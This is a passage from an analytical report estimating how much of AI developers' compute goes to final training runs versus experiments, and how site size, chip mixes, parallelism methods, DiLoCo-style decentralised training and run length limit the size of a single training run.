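The ranges in the last row are rough calculations from the stated assumptions. The assumed ranges for prices and pretraining utilisation could put a total off by a factor of two in either direction. For OpenAI, the uncertainty about GPT-4.5 alone is a factor of about 2.3. Uncertainty about the models' FLOP would widen the ranges further. Even so, final runs come out below half of R&D compute at each company.

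The figure for MiniMax depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generation model that accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run spending. Denain and Wu could only place its cost between $5 million and $51 million. If they leave out the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's R&D compute falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. They point out that this is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue. If it also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, final runs' share for the company's other models would be about 18%.

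MiniMax's 22.6% is uncertain for a second reason. The R&D total of $141 million covers four quarters, but Epoch AI's comparison of company spending gives almost the same amount, $142 million, for only the first three quarters of 2025. If the shorter period is right, adding a fourth quarter at the same rate would raise the total and lower the share to about 17%.

Z.ai's share is sensitive to the assumed delay between spending and release because the company's spending grew quickly, with $183 million of the $216 million total falling in the second half of the period. If Z.ai paid for its models two quarters before release instead of one, the matching R&D spending would be closer to $140 million and the share about 19%. However, the total covers only computing services bought from others, and including the hardware Z.ai owns would lower the share.

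Multiplying the two splits gives final runs as a share of all compute spending. OpenAI's share in 2024 was about 7% ($480 million of $6.8 billion), or roughly 3–16% given the uncertainty above. Z.ai's share is about 12% and MiniMax's about 18%, although each company's inference figures cover a slightly different period from its R&D figures.

The 7% is a share of a full year's compute, so it does not mean that a 90-day ceiling was 14 times too high. If OpenAI had done all its final runs of 2024 within the same 90 days, they would have occupied about 29% of its average fleet for that year, and the ceiling would have been 3.5 times their total compute. A ceiling based on the year-end fleet would have been about 6 times that total, because the fleet was growing so quickly. The factor was higher for any single run, since each used only part of the total.

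Final runs took 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, but that share may not hold for later years. Inference's share roughly doubled by 2025, so if final runs still took 9.6% of R&D compute, they would have fallen to about 5% of the total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, three times the 2025 level, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. At the 2024 share, final runs would take $3.5 billion of that.

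### What the rest of R&D compute does

Much of the remainder goes to tests on small models. For example, a team with a new way of choosing training text can train two small models, one with the change and one without, and compare their loss, which is the error in their predictions of text left out of training. By repeating the test at several sizes, the team can project how a much larger model would perform. Kaplan cites forecasting the strength of a pretrained model as an example of how loss is useful.

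Training a test model with a tenth of the final model's parameters on a tenth of the data takes a hundredth of the compute. If a developer puts 10% of its R&D compute into final runs, the other 90% is enough for 900 tests of that size, or nine more full-size runs, per final run.

Some experiments use many chips for a short time. For example, an engineer who finds a faster way for chips to exchange data doesn't need to train a whole model to show that it works, because the faster method doesn't change the mathematical result. But the speedup may appear only when thousands of chips work together, so the test still needs a large cluster.

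Before a final run, developers also run rehearsals, often called "derisking runs", to test whether a recipe that worked on small models still works on bigger ones. In an interview for Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, an Anthropic researcher described weighing experiments by cost and benefit. Useful results go to the people who decide on the big training runs. The aim is to reduce uncertainty before the company commits the compute.

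Developers also use R&D compute to generate synthetic training data and to develop models that they never release. Epoch AI's estimates leave out any model that a company sold directly to customers without a public release. Denain and Wu think the omission matters little, because such models were probably small modifications of released ones.

Developers also run inference for their own use. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose categories for companies to use when they disclose how they allocate their compute. Their "internal inference" category covers tests of a model's abilities, coding agents that work for the staff, and the attempts at tasks that a model makes during reinforcement learning. Those attempts are part of the final run if the company goes on to release the model, so a company could report a lot of internal inference and little training when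 much of that inference was training.

Dean and Larsen also count idle chips separately: spares for broken ones, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. Companies have to pay for these too, so a split by spending puts their cost under R&D or inference, even though they contribute to neither.

### Anthropic's snapshot of its own research

In September 2026 Anthropic published some figures on how it divides its research compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with how much of the research AI does and how well people oversee AI agents. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company's reasoning is that computing power fuels AI research and is one of the easier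 inputs to verify.

Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's R&D compute in the week of 13–20 July, and research driven by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The second percentage suggests that AI agents doing research had become a substantial user of chips. It is larger than the 9.6% that all of OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. But neither percentage separates final runs from experiments, and one week is a poor guide to a whole year because final runs start and stop. This week ended four days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, according to the release dates in Willison (2026).

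Anthropic says most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which allows a rough check on the share of its R&D compute that goes to final runs. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. If R&D took two-thirds of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, R&D compute cost about $6 billion. One run of that size would be a little over 2% of this total, and ten would be less than a quarter.

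The statement doesn't set an upper bound on Anthropic's final runs. Vladimir_Nesov, in backslashN's thread, reads it as leaving room for the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Successive Claude versions may also share a base model, in which case ten releases would involve fewer than ten full runs. Still, the check shows that a company can spend billions of dollars on R&D compute in six months while most of its models stay under 10^26 FLOP.

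In a video for Anthropic's share sale, quoted by Willison, co-founder Tom Brown explains the company's heavy research spending to investors by describing the discovery of "compute multipliers", improvements that reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. With a multiplier of 4, a developer can use 25 units of compute to train a model that would have needed 100, or use all 100 to train one that would have needed 400. The experiments that lead to a multiplier use chips now, but they allow later final runs to use less compute or produce better models with the same amount.

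The share going to experiments could rise further as AI takes over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI makes a research team four times as productive but the team has the same number of chips, progress speeds up by a factor of only about 2.1, because the researchers have more ideas than they can test. Quadrupling the chips as well gives the full factor of four. A developer whose researchers have become more productive therefore gains more from each chip it gives them. These figures come from an equation whose exponents are assumptions, though Tadepalli says the main conclusion doesn't depend on this exact equation.

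### Whether followers need fewer experiments

A company behind the leaders should be able to skip some experiments, because the leaders have already found out what works. It can pick up their ideas from publications and rumours, train on the answers of a leading model, or study that model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. Even knowing that something is possible helps a follower decide where to look. If this is right, followers should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs than the leaders do.

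MiniMax fits this prediction, with 22.6% to OpenAI's 9.6%. There is also evidence that it learned from a leader. Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude in a distillation campaign, more than the Chinese developers DeepSeek or Moonshot did. Z.ai's share, 12.3%, is much closer to OpenAI's. Its GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which could mean that Z.ai also trained on Claude's answers, but Denain and Wu give this little weight because the web is full of AI-written text.

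The difference between 22.6% and 9.6% is within the error of the estimates, whose ranges overlap from 11% to 22%. Most of the difference disappears without the Hailuo models, so MiniMax's high share could come from an expensive video model.

More precise numbers for the same three companies would still not show whether OpenAI differs from the other two because it is ahead. It is the only leader among the three, and it differs from the others in other ways too. It spent at least 23 times as much on R&D compute as either of them. Its figures are for 2024, while most of theirs are for 2025, when more of the methods for training reasoning models were public. Anything peculiar to OpenAI in that year would look like an effect of being ahead. Telling the two apart would require data on several leaders and several followers over the same period, preferably with similar products.

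Distillation also makes the comparison harder. A follower that buys answers from Claude is paying Anthropic to generate part of its training data, and that spending may not appear in the follower's own R&D compute bill. If it doesn't, the final run's share of that bill would rise even if the follower was experimenting just as much. According to Willison's summary of a Financial Times report, Anthropic told investors that distillation had accounted for 5–7% of its revenue. Willison calculates that at 5%, other labs spent over half a billion dollars on it in the second quarter of 2026, which is several times MiniMax's R&D compute bill for a year.

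Even if followers run fewer experiments, the effect on the ceiling is modest. Using MiniMax's share of R&D instead of OpenAI's changes the ceiling by a factor of 2.4.

### What cluster logs show

Logs from individual computing clusters seem at first to contradict these accounts. They measure chip time directly, by recording which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu et al., 2024) studied six months of logs from 2023 for two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had 4,704 Nvidia A100s between them. In one of the clusters, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs but 94% of the GPU time. Tests of finished or half-finished models made up 93% of the jobs and used less than 1% of the GPU time.

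In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance between small and large jobs at Meta. They analysed 11 months of logs from two research clusters with a total of about 24,000 A100s. Over 90% of the jobs ran on a single eight-GPU server, but together these jobs used less than 10% of the GPU time.

The 94% in Shanghai covers every pretraining job in the cluster log, including rehearsals, abandoned attempts and models that the laboratory never released, while Epoch AI's 9.6% for OpenAI covers only the runs that led to a released model. A large job in a log is not necessarily a final run, and one final run can appear as many jobs because engineers restart it after each failure.

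A cluster built for pretraining isn't representative of a company's whole fleet. Suppose a developer has four clusters of equal size. One spends 94% of its time on pretraining, and the others serve users and run small experiments. Pretraining then takes about 24% of the fleet's time. If a third of that pretraining is for models the company releases, final runs take about 8% of the fleet's time, close to their share of OpenAI's spending in 2024.

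The Shanghai and Meta logs are from before reasoning models became common, and their chips were already a generation old. Reinforcement learning and coding agents now take up chip time, but these workloads hardly existed in those clusters. The logs are still useful as a warning against judging a fleet by its number of jobs, because in both clusters most jobs were small but most of the chip time went to large ones.

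### Shares of money and shares of chips

All the splits for whole companies are shares of spending, and Denain and Wu point out that a share of spending differs from a share of the FLOP performed. Experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs because they fail more often, researchers stop to fix errors, and chips sit idle between tests. In a final run, engineers work to keep the hardware busy throughout. If final runs took 10% of the chip-hours at 40% utilisation and experiments took 90% at 20%, final runs would account for 18% of the FLOP.

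The lower percentage is the right one to use for a fleet ceiling. The ceiling is calculated as if every chip in the fleet worked at the efficiency of a final run, so the estimate should depend on the share of chip time that final runs take up, regardless of how efficient the experiments are. Taking 18% of the ceiling in this example would nearly double the estimate of the final runs' compute.

A run's share of spending equals its share of chip time only if every chip-hour costs the same. Epoch AI's estimates don't meet this condition, because they price final runs at an assumed market rate but count R&D spending at whatever rate the company paid. If OpenAI paid $4 an hour for capacity that Epoch AI priced at $2, its final runs took twice the share of chip time that the estimate gives.

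Chip prices also differ within one company. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its spending on compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If the short-term chips cost twice as much per hour as the rest, that half of the money bought only a third of the chip-hours. If Anthropic used those chips mainly to serve customers, its accounts for the quarter would overstate the share of its fleet that was unavailable for research.

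## How many chips can train one model together

Final training runs use a small share of a developer's compute over a year, but that share doesn't determine how many chips one run could use at once. The reference ceiling counts all of the developer's chips. But chips that train one model have to exchange data throughout the run, and a large developer's chips are spread across many sites and often come from several manufacturers.

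### Dividing the work

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text, usually millions of tokens, and predicts every token from the ones before it. The chips then work backward through the model to calculate the gradient, which gives the change in each parameter that would reduce the error, and update the parameters. Each step starts from the parameters that the last one produced, so two steps can't run at the same time. Extra chips help only if they can share the work within a step.

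The text passes through a stack of layers, around a hundred in a large model. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives, called activations, by large grids of parameters and passes the results on. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024), a theoretical study co-written at Epoch AI, describes four ways to divide this work among chips.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own part of the batch. The groups calculate gradients separately, then average them so that every copy gets the same update. They need to average gradients only once per step.

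Tensor parallelism splits the grids of parameters inside each layer across chips. Each chip computes only part of each result, so the chips have to add their parts before the next multiplication can start. They do this about four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips, as on an assembly line. Each stage sends its activations to the next, which takes little bandwidth, but the later stages sit idle until the first work reaches them. Developers therefore split the batch into microbatches and send them through one after another. With N stages and m microbatches, each stage is idle for (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m) of the time, or 19% for 16 stages and 64 microbatches. A newer schedule fills the gaps with parts of the backward calculation that no other stage needs, and can eliminate the idle time.

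Expert parallelism works only for "mixture-of-experts" models, whose layers contain several alternative sets of parameters, called experts. Each token uses only one or a few of them. The experts are on different chips, and each token's activations are sent to the chips that hold its experts.

The four methods put very different loads on the network. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to a model with 120 billion parameters in 100 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, with a batch of 4 million tokens and an eight-way split. The expert row is for a mixture-of-experts model with layers of the same size.

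| Method | What the chips exchange | When | Numbers sent per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Activations | Between stages | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Activations | At nearly every layer | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results | Several times per layer | 138 trillion |

Tensor parallelism sends about 80 times as much traffic between chips as data parallelism, and the chips can do little else until it arrives. Large runs still use it alongside other methods, because the traffic from any single method grows as the work is split more finely. In the simplest version of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the most efficient way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the data and pipeline splits and quadruple the tensor split.

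### Fast links are short

The fastest links connect chips inside one server or rack. Nvidia's older servers join eight chips this way, and its newer racks join 72. In an example from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, each chip can exchange 600 gigabytes a second with others in its server but only 50 with chips in other servers. The switches shared across a building or campus may not be able to carry every chip's traffic at full speed. In Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1, for instance, the links between groups of 3,072 chips had a seventh of the capacity of the links within them.

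All the chips at a site share a few cables to other cities. If 100,000 chips share a link of 10 terabits a second, each gets 12.5 megabytes a second, 1/4,000 of what it gets between two servers.

Distance also adds delay. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km of optical fibre. That hardly matters for data parallelism, which needs only one exchange per step. Tensor parallelism across the same distance would need some 400 exchanges for each forward and backward pass through a 100-layer model, adding at least 2 seconds each time. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism within a server or rack, run pipeline and expert parallelism across a building, and use data parallelism to connect buildings or cities.

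### Two sites and a trillion parameters

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion parameters at two sites, and each step takes 20 seconds of computation. If the gradient for each parameter takes 2 bytes, each site has to send 2 terabytes (16 terabits) to the other at every step.

| Link speed | Transfer time | Step without overlap | Step with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 terabit/s | 16 s | 36 s | about 23 s |
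| 10 terabits/s | 1.6 s | 21.6 s | just over 20 s |

One site working alone would need 40 seconds to process the same batch. Adding the second site doubles the number of chips, but on the slower link, without overlap, it saves only 4 seconds. On the faster link, it nearly doubles training speed.

Overlap means sending some gradients while the chips are still calculating others. The backward calculation starts at the last layer and takes about two-thirds of the step, so the first gradients are ready after roughly 7 seconds. If a 16-second transfer starts at that point, it ends at about 23 seconds, and only about 3 of its 16 seconds add to the step time. The saving is smaller if each site processes its share in several microbatches, because the gradients are complete only during the last one. A developer can avoid the remaining wait by letting each update arrive a step or two late, which does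 little harm to the model if the delay is short.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a much larger run, of 5 × 10^28 FLOP on 10 gigawatts of chips. The chips are spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each training step takes about 5 seconds. To keep each data exchange under a quarter of a second, neighbouring sites need links of 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that this network would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $150 billion for the racks of chips. Even if the exchanges did not overlap with computation, they would add at most five days to a 100-day run.

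For a developer that can already afford the chips, the price of fibre is a minor obstacle. Getting permission to lay it across several states could take longer, and the extra links give the run more ways to fail.

### Batches that are too large

Data parallelism can use more chips only if each chip has enough text to process. An H100 needs to multiply matrices of about 900 by 900 to keep its arithmetic units busy. With smaller matrices, those units sit idle while data arrives from memory. Adding chips therefore either leaves each one with too little work to run efficiently or requires a larger batch.

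Larger batches help up to a point. The gradient from one batch is an estimate, and more text makes it less noisy. Once the estimate is good enough, further text barely improves the step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier research:

improvement per step = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

A batch of the critical size gives half of the largest possible improvement. Doubling the batch raises this to two-thirds, so twice the computation yields a third more progress. A batch ten times the critical size gives 91%.

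The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because a better model makes subtler errors that take more text to detect. Nobody knows exactly how fast it grows, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assume it grows with the sixth root of training compute. At that rate, a run with 1,000 times the compute could use a batch about 3 times larger. DeepSeek reported faster growth, close to the cube root, which would allow a batch about 10 times larger.

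### The shortest possible step

A training step also takes a minimum amount of time, however many chips share it, because the layers must be computed in order. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication on an A100, and allow 9 microseconds when the chips also have to communicate. With 100 layers and two multiplications per layer in each of the forward and backward passes, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.

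This leads to an absolute limit on the size of a run:

- Ninety days has room for about 2.2 billion steps of 3.6 milliseconds.
- At 4 million tokens per step, the model sees 8.6 × 10^15 tokens.
- At the usual 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 4.3 × 10^14 parameters.
- The 6 × P × D rule then gives about 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

Long before that, chips spend more of their time waiting for data. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulation of three-month runs on H100s, utilisation drops below 80% of what one chip can sustain at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 7 × 10^28 for mixture-of-experts models. The largest run at the time was about a hundredth of that size. Developers can train beyond this point, but less efficiently. Doubling the chips still makes training about 60–70% faster when link speed is the bottleneck, but no faster when the minimum step time is the bottleneck.

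At the reference settings, a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP would occupy about 6.5 million H100s for 90 days. Even at 80% utilisation, it would take over 3 million. No developer had that many at the end of 2025, when OpenAI's whole fleet had a reference ceiling of 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP. But in May 2026, Epoch AI thought OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to roughly quadruple their capacity again that year, which would bring OpenAI to about 7 million H100e.

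The threshold has probably risen too. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simplified formula, it increases with the square of the batch size, which they assumed to be 4 million tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 with batches of up to 63 million tokens. With everything else equal, a batch 16 times larger raises the threshold about 250-fold, although V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and for those the formula offsets part of the increase. Later research cited by Epoch AI suggests that the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of training text. That would allow 1.1 billion tokens per batch in the 10-gigawatt example.

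Hardware has also helped, because a rack of 72 closely linked chips allows much more tensor parallelism than a server of eight. In the 2024 simulation, linking every H100 at the speed of chips in one server raised the threshold twentyfold, to 4 × 10^29 FLOP, but real racks link far fewer chips at that speed.

All these figures come from theory. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph leave out broken chips and warn that their simplified estimates could be off by a factor of 10 or 100. The 10-gigawatt example doesn't test their result, because it assumes that engineers have already solved coordination inside each of Epoch AI's hypothetical sites. Still, most of the uncertainty is about how far the limit lies above today's fleets.

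### The largest sites

Electricity limits a run much sooner. A site can use only as many chips as it can power, and in the United States, requests for grid connections of 200 megawatts (MW) or more take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, updated in November, ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. The table covers only power for computing equipment. The count for Colossus 2 comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, and the other two counts are earlier Epoch AI projections for June and November 2026.

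| Site | Main AI users | Power | H100e | Reference ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | about 0.8 million | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 946 MW | 1.11 million | 3.4 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | about 1.0 million | 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |

New Carlisle has the most power but not the most computing capacity, because its Amazon Trainium2 chips supply about 750 H100e per megawatt, while the newer Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 supply nearly 1,200. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

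Each of these sites could support a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP if one developer used the whole site. But Colossus 2 has three users, and Epoch AI counts buildings up to roughly 10 km apart as one data centre even if no network connects them. The chips at one listed site may therefore form separate clusters.

Comparing each developer's fleet with its largest site at the end of 2025 shows how much of the overstatement factor could come just from chips being spread across sites.

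| Developer | Fleet, H100e | Largest site in Epoch AI's tracker, H100e | Fleet ÷ site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | New Albany, Ohio: 210,000 | 7.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Temple, Texas: 170,000 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Fairwater Atlanta: 370,000 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | New Carlisle, Indiana: 470,000 | 2.5 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Colossus 1 or 2: 280,000 each | 2.2 |

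Some of these ratios are uncertain. OpenAI shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, so it may use only part of the site. Meta's ratio would be 2.4 if the table used its Prometheus site, which had reached 410,000 H100e by 18 January 2026. The tracker focuses on sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it may omit an older cluster.

For Anthropic, counting only New Carlisle lowers the ceiling from 37 × 10^26 FLOP to about 14 × 10^26 FLOP. This still leaves most of the gap between the ceiling and the company's claim unexplained.

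Building larger sites won't necessarily close the gap between the capacity of a single site and that of a whole fleet. The capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Four of the five fleets grew faster than that in 2025.

### Fleets with several kinds of chip

Anthropic's fleet mixes Trainium, TPU and Nvidia chips. Each family has its own software, memory and internal network, so to train one model across all three, engineers would have to adapt the run to each family and keep the faster chips from waiting for the slower ones.

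Epoch AI's central estimate is that Trainium2 accounted for 52% of Anthropic's power at the end of 2025. Based on Epoch's efficiency figures, Anthropic had about 540,000 H100e of Trainium and 650,000 H100e of TPUs and Nvidia chips combined. The roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana made up most of the Trainium share. A run using only Trainium chips would have had a reference ceiling of about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and the ceiling for the whole fleet was 2.2 times as high.

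This factor of 2.2 overlaps with the factor of 2.5 for location, because the Indiana campus is both Anthropic's largest site and its largest block of one kind of chip. Multiplying them would correct for the same thing twice.

Different chip families are easier to combine across sites than within a single site. Tensor parallelism requires chips to exchange partial results thousands of times a minute. Two sites that use data parallelism exchange only gradients, which any chip can add up. The developer can give the slower site a smaller part of each batch so that both finish together, but must still make the arithmetic on the two kinds of chip agree closely enough for both copies of the model to learn the same thing. A simpler solution is to give each family its own job, such as training on Trainium and serving customers on TPUs.

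### Runs that span several sites

Google has trained models across multiple sites for years. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Google's first Gemini model used several data centres, though how many and how far apart they were is unknown. For Gemini 2.5, Google used data parallelism across several nearby buildings.

Google's sites also suit training one model across several data centres. According to SemiAnalysis, Google's largest AI data centres cluster in two regions, one in Ohio and one in Iowa and Nebraska. In the second region, three sites are about 15 miles apart, a fourth is about 50 miles away, and Google has been upgrading the fibre between them. At the end of 2025, the Ohio sites in Epoch AI's tracker (New Albany, Columbus and Lancaster) together had about 440,000 H100e. If Google can train across all three Ohio sites, the ratio of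 DeepMind's fleet to its largest usable cluster falls from 7.5 to 3.6.

Microsoft has said it wants to network its large AI data centres so that it can train models across distant regions. Two of them, Fairwater Atlanta and Fairwater Wisconsin, had about 1.2 million H100e between them by mid-June 2026, slightly more than Colossus 2. Microsoft shares both with OpenAI. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, as saying that the two companies' actions suggest they have worked out how to train across data centres, and that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion. This evidence is indirect, since the fibre could also carry customers' requests and copies of data, and it doesn't show that OpenAI has trained a released model this way.

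Nvidia has tested the approach at longer range, training a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### Synchronising less often

All these runs exchange gradients at every step, which requires fast links. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. It then averages the changes in the copies' weights and uses that average, with some momentum from earlier rounds, to update a shared model from which every site continues training.

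With up to 500 steps between exchanges, DiLoCo transfers about 500 times less data and loses only a little quality. In the trillion-parameter example, one exchange takes 1,600 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits a second, a hundredth of the slower speed in the table. One exchange every 500 steps adds 16% to the 10,000 seconds of computation those steps take.

The loss of quality grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one copy to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continues, a run with 10,000 copies would need about six times the FLOP of an ordinary run to produce an equally good model. A ceiling in FLOP doesn't capture this loss, because the chips still do all the arithmetic but that arithmetic improves the model less.

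Later versions need even less bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo sends the model in pieces, one at a time, while training continues, and shrinks the numbers it sends to 4 bits. Altogether, it needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. Other methods send only the most important part of each update. *DeToNATION* (From, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that its version reached a similar error to full synchronisation and trained substantially faster.

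In Google's newest version, the sites also no longer wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing the chips into groups that each train at their own speed. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text. If chips in one group fail, the other groups keep training.

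In a test with a 5-billion-parameter model and a trillion tokens of text, eight such groups averaged 69.8 on a set of language tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training. On image tests they scored 58.8 against 58.7. These averages are probably too coarse to rule out a moderate loss, since training with a third less compute might not change them much.

The same method makes mixed hardware easier to use. Douillard and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of TPU, with the slowest group 18% behind the fastest, and then added artificial differences in speed. When every group waited for all the others, 16% of the chips' time was wasted. Removing the wait eliminated this waste and left the scores about the same. Removing the grace period lowered the average image score from 37 to 26. Both generations were Google's own, so the experiment is little evidence of how well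 the method would combine TPUs with Trainium or Nvidia chips.

Idle chips can also join a run for part of the day. In another test, a run that started with four groups gained 12 more at intervals, to simulate customer demand falling at night. It finished in 62% of the original time, compared with 80% for ordinary data parallelism using the same extra chips. If this works at full scale, a developer could train on some of the chips that serve its users.

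Nobody has yet shown these methods working at close to full scale. The largest example in *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) is a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained across four US regions over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second. Training ran more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional methods over the same links. The 5-billion-parameter test took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which ten H100s could do in 90 days at the reference settings.

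Independent groups that train over the ordinary internet have gone further. Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 200 times less than 10^26 FLOP. About 20 participants contributed eight Nvidia B200s each, according to Clark in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter on AI research. Epoch AI found that the compute used by such projects had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs, but doubts that they can gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

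### Reinforcement learning over slow links

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining. Most of the chips generate attempts at tasks, and a smaller group uses the scored attempts to update the model. The generating chips don't need to exchange gradients. They send back text, about 40 kilobytes for a 10,000-token answer, and occasionally receive a new copy of the model. For a trillion-parameter model, that copy is 2 terabytes, which takes under three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link.

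The generating chips can also keep working while they wait for the new copy of the model. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, they use a version that is often two to five updates old, and training still works. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, this way, using over 800 machines connected over the internet to generate attempts. Those machines used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the model.

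At that ratio, only a fifth of the chips need to be at the same site. Anthropic's Indiana campus held 39% of the company's fleet at the end of 2025, so Anthropic could in principle have used all its chips to train one model during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's largest site, with 21% of its fleet, was also just big enough. The ratio could be lower for a leading developer, because Prime Intellect had to generate extra attempts to make up for the many it discarded as useless for training. But as reinforcement learning takes up more of each final run, the size of the largest site matters less.

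### Whether one site is still the limit

Most recent models are too small for the size of a single site to limit their training compute. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s at the reference settings, or 7% of what Anthropic had in Indiana at the end of 2025. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models were smaller than that, as the company says, the size of the Indiana campus did not limit how much compute they were trained with.

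The largest runs have come closer to their site's ceiling. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example is 100 times the size of Grok 4, which Epoch considered the largest run at the time, so Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. SpaceXAI's only large site in early 2025, Colossus 1, held about 200,000 H100e and had a reference ceiling of 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A run the size of Grok 4 would have needed most of the site for three months. Colossus 2 could now support a run nearly seven times larger.

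New sites should be large enough for the biggest training runs for a few more years. When Epoch AI launched its data centre tracker, it projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e. No site is that big yet, but two are due to pass 3 million around the end of 2027, at least when measured in 8-bit arithmetic. By 2030 the largest runs could need 4–16 gigawatts, according to another Epoch AI projection, but the largest site now planned will have about 2.3. Epoch AI expects developers to fill single campuses first, because these are simpler to run, and to spread a run over several sites only when they can't get enough power in one place.

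Developers therefore mostly stay within one site by choice, and those with fast fibre between their sites can already train across several. The largest site, or the largest group of linked sites, is a better guide than the whole fleet to the likely size of a pretraining run. On the figures for the end of 2025, counting only the largest site lowers the ceiling by a factor of 2 to 7.5. That site's capacity is not a safe upper bound, because a developer determined to use more of its fleet could pay for fibre to link its sites.

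## How long a run lasts and how much of the chips' speed it uses

The reference ceiling is also based on a 90-day run at 40% utilisation, and published runs have differed from each of these figures by a factor of about three or four.

### Why a run doesn't last all year

A developer with available chips could train one model for a year or more, but chips and training methods improve so fast that a run started later can overtake it. Suppose the two together improve fourfold a year, and a two-year run starts in January 2026. A rival with the same budget starts in January 2027 and gets four times as much useful training per day. The rival catches up in four months, when the first run still has eight months to go.

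Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, a report for Epoch AI, turned this argument into a formula. A developer has to finish by a fixed date T and chooses a start date S. The useful compute that its budget buys per day grows exponentially at a rate g, and the developer is stuck with whatever it has on the start date. The total by the deadline is therefore

useful compute = H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

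where H₀ is the useful compute per day at time zero. Starting later makes the run shorter but makes every remaining day more productive. The two effects balance when the length of the run is

L = T − S = 1/g

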